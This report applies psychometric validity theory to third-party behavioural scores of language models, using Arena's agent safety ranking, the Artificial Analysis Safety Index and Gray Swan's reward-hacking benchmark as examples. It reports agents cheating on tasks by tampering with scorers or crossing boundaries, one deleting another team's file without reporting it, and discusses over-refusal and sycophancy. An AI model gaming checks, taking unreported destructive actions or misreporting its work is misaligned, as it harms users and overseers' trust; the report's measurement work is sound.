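# Validity evidence for third-party behavioural scores of language models

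## What behavioural scores are and what testing standards ask of them

A behavioural score is a number, grade or rank that describes how a language model tends to behave, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests, deceives or flatters its users, or cheats on tasks. A capability score, by contrast, describes what a model can do at its best, such as the share of a set of mathematics problems it solves. Developers publish behavioural scores for their own models, and outside companies, universities and non-profits publish them too. This report calls these outside organisations *scorers*.

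A firm choosing a model for its customer service, a journalist comparing developers and a regulator deciding whom to inspect may all read the same score, and each wants a different conclusion from it. Whether the score supports the conclusion is a question of *validity*, a term from educational and psychological testing. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of a score for a stated use. On this definition no score is valid in itself. A high refusal rate might be good evidence that a model will turn down a plain request for malware, and poor evidence that an agent running on the same model will leave other people's files alone. (An agent is a language model with tools, so that it can run commands or send messages as well as write.)

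### From test item to published number

Most scorers follow similar steps, and Arena's agent safety ranking of 3 December 2026 shows them in a simple form. Arena is a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and it usually ranks models by users' blind votes. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), gives the details of the safety ranking.

The process starts with the *item*, a single task or question. Arena picked 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations between users and models, choosing ones about cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy that it thought a model should refuse. The score therefore depends on a judgement made before any model has answered.

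The tested model then answers each request. Arena gave every request five times to each of 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), for a total of 3,675 runs per model. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no network connection and no access to real accounts. Each answer is a sequence of messages and tool calls, rather than the paragraph of text that a plain question-and-answer test would produce.

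A *judge*, which may be a person or another language model, then grades each answer. Arena used other models to decide whether the tested model had actually helped in each run. The grading rule can matter a good deal. 凤凰网 reported that in 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before finally refusing. A judge that reads only the final message would grade such a run as a refusal, but one that reads the log of tool calls might not.

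The compliance rate is the share of all 3,675 runs in which the model complied, and it describes a user who asks once. It was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, with a mean of about 15% over the 15 models. Another correct summary of the same runs is the share of requests that the model complied with at least once in five tries, which describes a user who keeps asking. By that measure the mean is 28.8% and the figure for M3.1 Flash is 68.3%.

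Any average also weights its components, whether or not the scorer chose the weights deliberately. The compliance rate in Arena's test was 18.9% for fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks. With the same behaviour, the same models would have averaged 17.4% over those two categories on a test with four fraud requests for every cyberattack request, and 13.1% on a test with the opposite mix. When a scorer combines several tests into a *composite score*, the weights become explicit, but they are still a choice.

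The last step is to rank the models, which discards the size of the differences between their scores. Inkling 2 Small and Kimi K3.1 Pro are one place apart, although Kimi K3.1 Pro's compliance rate is more than twice as high. A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the list. Arena tested no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, so first place means first among 15 open-weight models.

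### Two scores published on 1 December 2026

Two more prominent scores appeared in the same week, and this report uses them as examples from here on. One is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, from a company that compares AI models for people choosing between them. The company's launch article, *Toward a safer future* (2026), presents the index as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index covered 56 models at launch.

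The index combines five evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The first four come from public evaluations (the "OR" in OR-Bench stands for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests). Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether a model still refuses when the user applies common adversarial techniques to get it to comply.

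A test of refusals alone would give top marks to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis therefore takes two rates, the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, and combines them in a "refusal-weighted mean", with the heavier weight on refusals because of the severity of the harms. If this is an ordinary arithmetic mean, it has the form

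S = wR + (1 − w)C,

where R is the refusal rate on harmful requests, C the compliance rate on harmless ones, and w a weight above one half. Suppose, purely for illustration, that w is two thirds. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones gets 83.3. So does a model that refuses 75% and answers 100%. The maker of an app for children would want the first of these, and a company that needs a patient assistant for its chemists might prefer the second, but the composite cannot tell them apart. The model that refuses everything still gets 66.7, so the formula reduces the reward for blanket refusal without removing it. (A harmonic mean would give that model zero.)

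The index covers less than its name might suggest, and Artificial Analysis is open about this. It launched the index together with an Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, which divides risks into cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index takes in offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). That is four of the 15 risk types the taxonomy gives as examples. Left for later are:

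- malicious tool calls and the extraction of a model's safety policy
- disclosure of personal information or training data, and model theft
- non-consensual sexual imagery
- deception, dark patterns (designs that manipulate users) and sycophancy
- AI profiling and marginalization

The company wanted to begin with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It put off areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, or depends heavily on context, such as privacy. This is a sensible way to get agreement on the grades, but it also means that lying to users has no effect on a model's Safety Index.

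Artificial Analysis developed the taxonomy with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Another 24 organisations supported the work, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, MITRE and Scale. Several of the partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, build language models themselves.

The company tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models locally, without safety classification systems (separate programs that screen requests and answers). This is meant to imitate what a motivated attacker would face, since an attacker can download an open-weight model and leave the filters off. The ranking may therefore compare proprietary models that have their developers' filters with open-weight models that have none. It also does not show how an open-weight model would score with filters added by a buyer.

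The other running example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests the security and safety of AI models. The tracker contains 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on single models. Press coverage focused on the score for one benchmark, Reward Hacking. Gray Swan defines this score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The benchmark covers 20 models, and lower scores are better. Gray Swan writes its own test items and keeps them private to keep them out of the training data for new models.

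*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The 25 scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores its work, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

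| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

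Four open-weight models, not in the table, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot made the open models near the bottom, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

Each score is an average of 25 cheating rates, one for each scenario. Faisal's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios cannot be right, because the smallest share of 25 scenarios above zero is 4%. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% is roughly what a model would get by cheating in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating in one run out of 25 in every scenario. Those would be very different agents to employ, and a buyer can go some way towards finding out which description fits Claude Opus 5.5 better, because Faisal notes that the company publishes its data per model and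 per environment.

Each score is also based on more than the 125 runs that 25 scenarios with five runs each would give. With 125 runs, the scores would move in steps of 0.8 percentage points. Neither 4.1% nor 62.8% fits such steps, so some scenarios presumably have several variants. The uncertainty is still considerable, as Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan is also a partner in the Artificial Analysis taxonomy, so the two running examples are not fully independent of each other.

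The Safety Index concerns what a model does when the user asks for something harmful, while the Reward Hacking score concerns what an agent does when the user asks for something ordinary. Both are treated as measures of safety, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction. Psychological testers have long had the same problem with words like "intelligence" and "anxiety".

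### How test theory came to its present view

In the first half of the twentieth century, many testers treated validity as a correlation. They judged a test for selecting pilots by how well its scores correlated with success in flight training, and the psychologist J. P. Guilford even wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. This method works when there is a respectable *criterion*, the outcome that scores are compared with. For a school examination, there is often no better measure to compare scores with, so educators asked instead whether the questions fairly sampled the syllabus. Neither method helps much with a test of anxiety, because anxiety has no syllabus and no agreed outcome.

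The American Psychological Association (APA)'s technical recommendations of 1954 recognised content, predictive, concurrent and construct validity. The 1966 edition merged predictive and concurrent validity into criterion-related validity, because both compare the test with an outside outcome and differ only in whether the outcome comes later or at the same time. This left content, criterion and construct validity, the three labels that most people still remember.

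Construct validity was the new idea in the 1954 recommendations. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who had both worked on them, explained it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A *construct* is a property that a score is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other constructs and, somewhere in the network, to things one can observe. Validating a test means checking those relations. For example, if a test measures honesty in language models, then models with high scores should also give reports of their work that match the logs, and training that rewards deception should lower the score. Making a model more knowledgeable should not by itself raise its score.

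When such a prediction fails, the test may not measure honesty, the theory of honesty may be wrong, or the study may have been poorly done. A test's defenders can therefore always blame the theory. The scheme also needs a theory with some content. Psychology has rarely had networks of laws as tight as the ones Cronbach and Meehl described, and the study of language model behaviour has even fewer.

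With three kinds of validity to choose from, a tester could pick the most convenient one and stop there. Robert Guion complained in 1980 that the profession had turned the three into a holy trinity. Samuel Messick's chapter "Validity" in the handbook *Educational Measurement* (1989) gives the fullest statement of the alternative, which treats validity as a single judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. Messick argues, roughly, that evidence about content concerns the items, but users draw conclusions from the scores, and faultless items can still yield meaningless scores if, for example, the grading is bad. A correlation with a criterion also needs interpretation, because the criterion is itself a measurement and might be a poor one. Both kinds of evidence therefore help to establish what the score means, but neither is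 enough alone.

Messick also described two general ways a score can go wrong. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of the property it is named for, as when a test of "safety" ignores deception. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ because of something other than that property. For example, a model might refuse fewer dangerous requests in Ukrainian because it understands Ukrainian badly, so a test in that language would partly measure language skill. Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as part of validity, which theorists still dispute.

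Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the unified account in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), arguing that it obscured a simple question by adding many others. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This standard is useful to keep in mind for behavioural scores, but difficult to apply to them, because a model may have no single property called safety that makes it both refuse to help with a weapon and leave a colleague's files alone.

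The testing profession mostly adopted Messick's view in its common rules, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the APA and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) issue the *Standards* jointly and are now revising the current edition, which dates from 2014. That edition treats validity as a property of the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, as in the definition above. It describes validation as building an argument, an idea that Michael Kane worked out as a chain of inferences, and sorts the evidence for such an argument into the same five sources as the 1999 edition.

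| Source of evidence | What it should establish | Familiar label | A question for the running examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover what the name and the claim promise | Content validity | Which harms does "safety" include in the index from Artificial Analysis? |
| Response processes | Answers and grades arise in the way the interpretation assumes | None of the old three | Does the judge recognise cheating in the scenarios from Gray Swan, and only cheating? |
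| Internal structure | The items relate to one another as the form of the score implies | Part of construct validity | Do the 25 scenarios have enough in common for one average to make sense? |
| Relations to other variables | The score agrees with the measures and outcomes it should agree with, and less with others | Criterion validity; convergent and discriminant validity | Do agents with low cheating rates also cheat less in customers' logs? |
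| Consequences | Using the score has the effects its users intend, and any harmful effects do not come from a flaw in the test | Consequential validity | Do developers make models refuse too much once the ranking is public? |

The old labels do not match the new scheme one to one, and "construct validity" causes the most confusion. In the modern view it covers all five sources of evidence, so it is nearly a synonym for validity. Many researchers still use it more narrowly, for internal structure together with convergent and discriminant evidence (agreement with other measures of the same construct, and weaker agreement with measures of different ones). Readers should ask a scorer who reports "good construct validity" which meaning they intend. "Criterion validity" fits more easily, under relations to other variables. The *Standards* cover *reliability*, how little a score would change if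 the measurement were repeated, in a separate chapter. Reliable scores can still be wrong, because a judge may make the same mistake every time.

The evidence that the *Standards* require depends on the claim, so a score does not always need all five sources. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, mostly needs evidence that the grades are right. Calling it the most trustworthy agent for a company's accounts department also requires evidence that the scenarios resemble the department's work and that the score predicts something that happens there. If the scorer makes only the first claim and a buyer assumes the second, the *Standards* make the buyer responsible for finding the additional evidence, because the buyer is using the test for a new purpose.

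### What changes when the test taker is a model

AERA, the APA and NCME wrote their rules for tests of people. Their definition of validity applies to models without much trouble, but their methods for gathering validity evidence apply less well because they rely on facts about people that do not hold for models.

Models are easier to retest than people. A person who sits the same test twice remembers the questions, gets tired or bored, and learns. A scorer can start a model afresh each time, with no memory of the last attempt, and repeat a question as often as the budget allows. In Arena, M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs overall, and at least once in five runs for 68.3% of requests. If it had the same chance of complying with every request, the second figure would have been about 95% (1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵), so its chance of complying must differ a great deal between requests. The model declined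 nearly a third of the requests all five times, and on the rest it complied in about 65% of runs (44.2 divided by 68.3). With a single run per request, a scorer could not have distinguished this model from one with a 44.2% chance of complying with every request. However, running the same 25 scenarios a thousand times would only measure more precisely how a model behaves in those 25, without adding information about any other scenario.

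Models also go out of date fast. A university can follow a group of students for four years to see whether an admission test predicted their grades, then apply the result to later applicants, because next year's eighteen-year-olds will be much like this year's. Gray Swan's tracker lists five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A new model can also behave differently from its predecessor. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. If a scorer spent two years collecting evidence on one model, few people would still be using that model by the end. Lasting evidence has to be about the scoring procedure, for instance by showing that low scores went together with good conduct in real use over several generations of models. Even then, applying that evidence to the next generation assumes that the pattern will hold.

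There are also very few models to study. Test makers routinely work with hundreds or thousands of test takers, and their main statistical tools depend on samples of that size. The Reward Hacking benchmark covers 20 models. If a scorer found a correlation of 0.5 between the cheating rates of 20 models and some measure of misconduct in real use, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from 0.07 to 0.77, so the relation could be strong or almost absent. With 500 test takers, the interval would run from 0.43 to 0.56.

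Those 20 models are also not independent of one another. Several belong to the same families, such as GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, and models in a family may share training data, methods and sometimes an underlying network. Faisal points out that the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from two developers. When survey statisticians estimate an average from a sample like this, they count n observations as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the number of members in each family and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family. For example, 20 models in five families of four, with a ρ of 0.8, would count as about six independent models (both the grouping and ρ are invented). Correlations lose precision for a similar reason, so the interval above is probably too narrow. The similarity within a family will vary by behaviour. Cheating rates among the Gemini 4 models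 ranged from 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, so a buyer cannot safely assume that an untested model will score the same as the most closely related one.

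## Stating the claim and choosing tasks that cover it

A scorer should write down what people will conclude from a score before running the test, because the evidence needed depends on that conclusion. Otherwise, the scorer will tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to collect, such as agreement between two judges, and use it to support a conclusion it has little to do with. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), the psychometrician Michael Kane observed that testers had plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind of validity evidence, but much less on which kinds a particular case called for.

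Kane's remedy was to write out the reasoning that leads from the test taker's answers to the final conclusion, and then look for evidence for each step. He later called this reasoning the *interpretation-use argument*. It becomes a validity argument once someone has weighed the evidence for every step. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, complain that researchers who test health professionals often leave out the interpretation-use argument, so readers can't tell what the evidence is supposed to support. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, recommend eight steps for validating such tests. The first three, which come before choosing or writing a test, are to define the construct, name the decision that will follow from the score, and list the assumptions, starting with the most doubtful.

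### From a model's answers to a buyer's decision

Kane usually divides the reasoning into four inferences. The table applies them to the conclusion "model A is safer than model B", which a reader might draw from seeing A ranked above B in the Safety Index.

| Inference | What the reader concludes | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to score | On the requests in the five evaluations, A balanced refusing and answering better than B | The judge recognises refusals correctly, and the formula weighs the two kinds of error sensibly | Response process evidence about answers and grades |
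| Generalisation: from score to all similar tasks | A would also beat B on other requests of the same kinds, and on another day | The requests are a fair sample of their kinds, and there are enough requests and runs | Content evidence, reliability, internal structure |
| Extrapolation: from tasks to real use | A does less harm than B when people use it | Models behave in use as they do in tests, and models that refuse well also do less harm in other ways | Convergent and discriminant evidence, correlation with a criterion |
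| Decision: from real use to action | We should choose A | The difference matters for our purpose, and choosing by this score does more good than harm | Evidence about consequences, and about the cost of each kind of error |

The scoring and generalisation steps only concern how models respond to certain kinds of request. The claim that a model is "safer" enters at the extrapolation step, which depends on two large assumptions. Language testers often separate these. According to Raymond and colleagues, they begin with a *domain description*, for the claim that the tasks represent the activities of interest, and put an *explanation* inference before extrapolation, for the claim that an underlying trait accounts for the scores. Kane offered his four inferences as examples, so a scorer can add or drop steps. A buyer who wants "the safer model" needs the explanation step, but one who only wants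 a chatbot that refuses to explain nerve agents can do without it, because that conclusion is about the same behaviour as the test.

Raymond and colleagues also write down the conditions under which each step would fail, which they call rebuttals, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. For example, A's higher refusal rate in the test suggests a higher refusal rate in a customer's product, unless the customer's instructions to the model change how it treats such requests. A buyer can check whether a rebuttal like this applies.

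Good evidence for one step does not make up for missing evidence at another. Doubling the number of requests in Artificial Analysis's index would strengthen the generalisation step but not the extrapolation step. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* shows how a scorer could report uneven evidence. This medical study examines a checklist for grading people who prepare a surgical robot for an operation. It presents the evidence for each of Kane's inferences separately, rates the decision step as the least developed, and concludes that the scores can guide training but do not yet justify accreditation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly advises regulators to set the standard of evidence before testing where they can, and not to let an average hide a serious weakness.

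The decision step can fail even when the other three hold. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often does not help. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Similarly, a refusal score might help a company that fears misuse of its public chatbot choose a model, but be a poor basis for a hospital's choice if the top-scoring model also refuses to discuss overdoses with doctors.

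The claim that model A is "safer than" model B also requires an argument for each model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure for both is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. Artificial Analysis, for example, removes safety filters only from open-weight models. This difference is appropriate for the claim that an attacker gets less help from A than from B, but not for the claim that A's training has made it more reluctant to help, because A's refusals might come from a filter that was left on.

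### What the scorer owes the reader

The *Standards* make the test developer responsible for stating the claim. Under Standard 1.1, developers should set out how they intend people to interpret and use the scores, describe the construct, and say which population the test is for. For a behavioural score, the population is a set of models in stated configurations, including the version, tools, filters and any standing instructions. Under Standard 1.2, developers should give a rationale for each intended interpretation and summarise the evidence. According to the accompanying comment, they should include findings that count against the interpretation.

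Under Standard 1.3, a developer should make clear when nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation of a score, or when the evidence contradicts it, and should strongly caution users. A scorer therefore has to anticipate the false claims that others will make with its score, as well as avoid making false claims itself.

Artificial Analysis states its construct clearly, as Standard 1.1 requires. It also says the index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose the most appropriate models for their use cases, which is a very broad purpose for a test of a few kinds of request. The most likely misreading comes from the name, since many people will take a high Safety Index to mean a safe model. An attentive reader can work out that it doesn't mean this, because the company calls the first version a starting point and lists what it leaves for later. Standard 1.3 calls for something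 more direct, such as a note next to the ranking that the index gives no information about whether an agent will damage files or mislead its user.

### How far the claim goes beyond the test

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that the wider the gap between what a test measured and what a claim is about, the stronger the evidence the claim needs. To find the gap, they first ask whether the claim is about a construct or something directly measurable, which they call a criterion even when it is the test result itself. They then ask whether the test measured what the claim is about and, if not, whether the inference from one to the other relies on a construct.

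Different claims based on Gray Swan's cheating rates need different evidence. "GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less often than Grok 4.7 on tasks like these" is about what Gray Swan measured. For this claim, Salaudeen and colleagues would mainly want evidence that the scenarios cover the relevant content and that the result holds in other settings where someone wants to apply it. "GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat less often when it maintains our software" is about something else that one can observe directly, so the most important evidence is that cheating rates in the scenarios predict cheating rates in software maintenance. "GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest" is about a construct. It requires evidence that results from different scenarios are related as a theory of honesty predicts, that the rates agree with other measures of honesty, and that they do not simply reflect some other property such as skill.

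Salaudeen and colleagues describe a similar series of claims for GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest is that a model can answer such questions, and the broadest is that it has general reasoning abilities that go beyond current human specialisation. An accuracy figure that supports the narrowest claim well can provide almost no support for the broadest.

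They disagree with Messick's view that all kinds of validity are aspects of construct validity. Following Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, they keep the kinds separate, because a test can be useful for prediction even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. This is attractive for behavioural scores, since a company can benefit from a cheating rate that predicts cheating in its own logs without having a theory of honesty. But without a theory it is hard to know when the prediction will stop working, which matters because new models arrive every few months.

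Evaluators can also use the framework in reverse, starting with an existing score and working out which claims it can support. Most buyers are in this position. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues more harshly that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack evidence of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues would reply that a poor measure of reasoning may still be a good measure of something narrower. This seems right, as long as people who quote the score also narrow their claims. But when working in reverse, there is a risk that scorers will narrow the claim to fit whatever evidence they find, while keeping the score's broad name.

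*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework to tests of whether AI agents might escape human control. It does not assess criterion validity because there are no established gold-standard measures to compare the tests with. Many behavioural scores also lack such a measure. It is then reasonable not to require the comparison, but the claim that would have depended on it remains unsupported, and the scorer should report this.

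### Turning a contested word into something testable

People use words like "safe", "honest" and "sycophantic" with confidence and mean different things by them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a procedure for such words, which they adapt from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has four levels:

- the *background concept*, which is everything people associate with the word
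- the *systematised concept*, an explicit definition that connects the word to things one can observe
- the *measurement instruments*, such as prompts, grading instructions and scoring rules
- the *measurements* that the instruments produce

Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their example. The same steps work for sycophancy. The definition and numbers below are only illustrative.

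The background concept of sycophancy is broad. A sycophantic model might praise bad essays, give up a correct answer as soon as the user objects, echo the user's politics or encourage foolish plans. Some people would also include a gushing tone, while others would count only false statements.

To systematise the concept, the scorer has to choose a specific definition. One option is to call a model sycophantic to the extent that its judgement of a fact or a piece of work moves towards what the user seems to want to hear, although the user has given no new evidence. This definition leaves out tone, and the scorer can apply it by comparing the model's answers to two prompts that differ only in the user's apparent wishes. The scorer then picks *indicators*, the variables to record, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees without giving a reason, or how many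 extra marks it gives an essay when the user claims to have written it. The scorer also has to decide how to combine the indicators. Since one of these is a percentage and the other a number of marks, it may be better to report them separately.

Writing out the definition shows that it misses some sycophancy. A model that gives every essay top marks, whoever wrote it, would score as free of sycophancy because its marks don't differ between the two conditions, although most people would call it very sycophantic. The scorer could add an indicator that compares the model's marks with those of experienced teachers, or rename the construct "shifting under social pressure". Either change is much easier to make before anyone has built the test.

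Outsiders can also help most at this stage. A teacher or a doctor can argue about a definition written in plain language, but would struggle to find the same choice in grading code. Wallach and colleagues give this as a main reason for keeping the definition separate from the instruments.

A test for abandoned answers might start with 200 factual questions, of which the model answers 160 correctly. After each correct answer, the scorer replies "I don't think that's right", and a judge records whether the model changes its answer. Suppose it changes 40 answers, or 25%. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with pleasing the user, because an unsure model can answer differently each time. The scorer therefore repeats the 160 questions with a neutral follow-up, such as asking for the answer again, and finds 16 changes, or 10%. Only the difference of 15 percentage points fits the definition.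 The scorer also needs a rule for the 40 questions the model first answered wrongly, since dropping a wrong answer merely because the user objected is sycophantic under this definition but also makes the model more accurate.

To apply the instrument, the scorer must decide which conversations the score describes. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems* suggests stating every claim as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Here, that could be the rate (amount) of abandoned correct answers (concept) among health questions that adults ask in English (population of instances). A scorer who cannot specify the population has no basis for generalising beyond the prompts tested.

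The last step is to question the results. Wallach and colleagues separate faults in the definition from faults in the instrument because they are corrected differently. The model that gives everyone top marks reveals a fault in the definition, which a better judge would not fix. Leaving out the neutral follow-up would be a fault in the instrument.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only at a high level, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a factually true generalisation counts. A scorer who tells a judge model to rate "how sycophantic" an answer is from 1 to 10 makes the same mistake. The definition then comes from the judge model's training and may change if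 the scorer switches judges.

An explicit definition does not prove that the construct is real or useful. Salaudeen and colleagues build on this procedure, but beyond a local definition they want predictions about how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour, as in the network Cronbach and Meehl described. They say no explicit network of this kind exists yet for AI. For sycophancy, a modest first prediction would be that models which abandon correct answers also give inflated marks to the user's own essays. If they do not, "sycophancy" may be a name for two separate habits.

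### When the name is wider than the content

The Safety Index shows how sensible decisions can lead to construct underrepresentation. Artificial Analysis started with harms that almost everyone condemns, hoping to give the industry a baseline to build on, and its partners identified these harms as the ones of most concern. But the launch article introduces the index with a different concern, that recent incidents have shown models pursuing whatever goal they receive persistently and resourcefully, often with harmful side effects. A model can refuse every harmful request in the index and still cause such side effects during an ordinary task. The closest entry in the taxonomy, malicious tool calls, is among the areas left for later.

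Whether the gap distorts the ranking depends on how models behave in the missing areas. If the models that refuse best also did best on deception, privacy and the rest, a narrow test would still rank them correctly. But suppose model A would score 90 on each of the four covered risk types and 60 on each of the other 11, while model B would score 80 on all 15. A would lead by ten points on the index but average 68 to B's 80 over the whole taxonomy. The index scores alone could not reveal this reversal. A scorer therefore has to either show that the covered areas predict the missing ones or choose a narrower name, such as "harmful request refusal index".

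A broad name also makes a score easy to confuse with others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has nearly the same name, but in it experts grade companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, from A to F. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages models' scores on six tests of high-risk behaviour, where lower scores are safer.

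### Choosing the tasks

The few hundred tasks in a test stand for an enormous number of possible ones. The scorer should start by writing down which behaviours, tools, languages and kinds of user this *domain* includes and excludes. To define and sample a domain, makers of employment tests observe the job, list its tasks, ask experts to rate how common and how critical each one is, and then draw a random sample from the tasks with high ratings. A scorer who tests agents could do the same with logs of real sessions, but would need experts to add the severe events that logs seldom contain.

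The next step is a grid, which testers call a blueprint, with behaviours on one side and contexts on the other. Medical examiners treat it as a condition for the generalisation inference, for instance in *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making*, which concerns the diagnosis of cerebral palsy. A blueprint for the sycophancy test could look like this, with an invented number of tasks in each cell:

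| Behaviour | Schoolwork | Health | Software | Personal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees | 40 | 40 | 40 | does not apply |
| Gives higher marks to the user's own work | 40 | does not apply | 40 | not tested |
| Leaves out a serious flaw or risk | 40 | 40 | 40 | not tested |

A cell can be empty because the behaviour rarely applies there or because the scorer has not tested it. Personal decisions seldom have a correct answer that a model could abandon, so that empty cell leaves no gap in the coverage. But models can keep quiet about the risks of a user's plan to leave a job, and a scorer who has not tested this should say so. The number of tasks in each cell does not have to match how often the situation occurs in real use, because buyers can weight the cells themselves if the scorer publishes a result for each one.

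A grid also lets evaluators count the combinations they haven't tested. Gray Swan's three kinds of cheating and 11 environments make 33 combinations, but there are only 25 scenarios. Unless some scenarios give the agent a chance to cheat in more than one way, at least eight combinations have no scenario.

Experts should then review the tasks. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple statistic for this in 1975, the content validity ratio. Each reviewer says whether a task is essential for measuring the construct, and

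CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of reviewers and n the number who answer yes. If nine out of ten do, the ratio is 0.8, and if five do, it is 0. The statistic only covers tasks that are already in the test, so it helps to ask reviewers what they would expect to find before they see any. Another useful check is to remove the labels and have reviewers sort the tasks into the grid. Tasks that often end up in the wrong cell probably measure something other than what the scorer intended.

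Standard 1.9 requires test developers to report how they chose their experts, what qualifies those experts, whether the experts worked independently and how far they agreed. These details matter for the Safety Index because some of the industry partners who helped identify the harms also build models. These partners are well placed to know what companies fear, but they also have an interest in which harms the index includes.

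Finally, the scorer should record which tasks it left out and why, because readers cannot correct for the effects of exclusions they don't know about. Leaving out a task because it falls outside the domain is harmless, but other exclusions affect the score. If a scorer drops tasks because judges disagreed about them, the test loses subtle cases and shifts towards blatant misconduct. If it drops tasks because every model passed, the failure rates on the remaining tasks are higher than they would be for the whole domain.

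### How often benchmark makers do this

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark makers handle these steps in practice. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three and 2020 to 2024 for the others. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. The team tested GPT-4o mini against human decisions on 50 articles, where it reached an F1 score (which combines missed articles and false alarms) of 84%, and then used it to screen the 2,189 for relevance. This left 522 articles, of which 29 expert reviewers accepted 445.

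The reviewers coded each article with a questionnaire about the phenomenon (the review's term for what a benchmark measures), the task, the metric and the claims. One reviewer read each article, and a second sorted the answers into a simpler set of categories.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
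| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
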